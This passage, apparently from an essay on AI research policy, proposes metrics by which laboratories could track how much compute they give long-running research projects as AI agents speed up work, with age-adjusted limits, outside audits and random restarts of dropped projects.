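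The share alone could mislead, because if total computing doubles while the share falls from 10% to 6%, long projects still get 20% more computing. The one-year limit also needs adjusting as research speeds up. At 1.7 times the old speed, a team does a year's work in about seven months, so a laboratory that now stops projects after seven months may be just as patient as before. Laboratories should report both the age of each project and how much work has gone into it.

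Laboratories already collect much of this information. OpenAI has published how it divides compute among its models and has classified what its researchers use agents for, including deciding what to continue. METR saw data on Anthropic's training compute in different areas. Either company could sort its research compute by project age and let an outside group check the totals.

A rising share of computing for long bets would be a good sign only if some of the old projects eventually worked. Otherwise the laboratory might just be using cheap agents to keep bad directions going, so it should track each year's group of projects without results, including the ones it stops, and restart a few of the stopped ones at random. If the restarted projects succeed about as often as the ones it kept, the laboratory is not choosing well which projects to keep.
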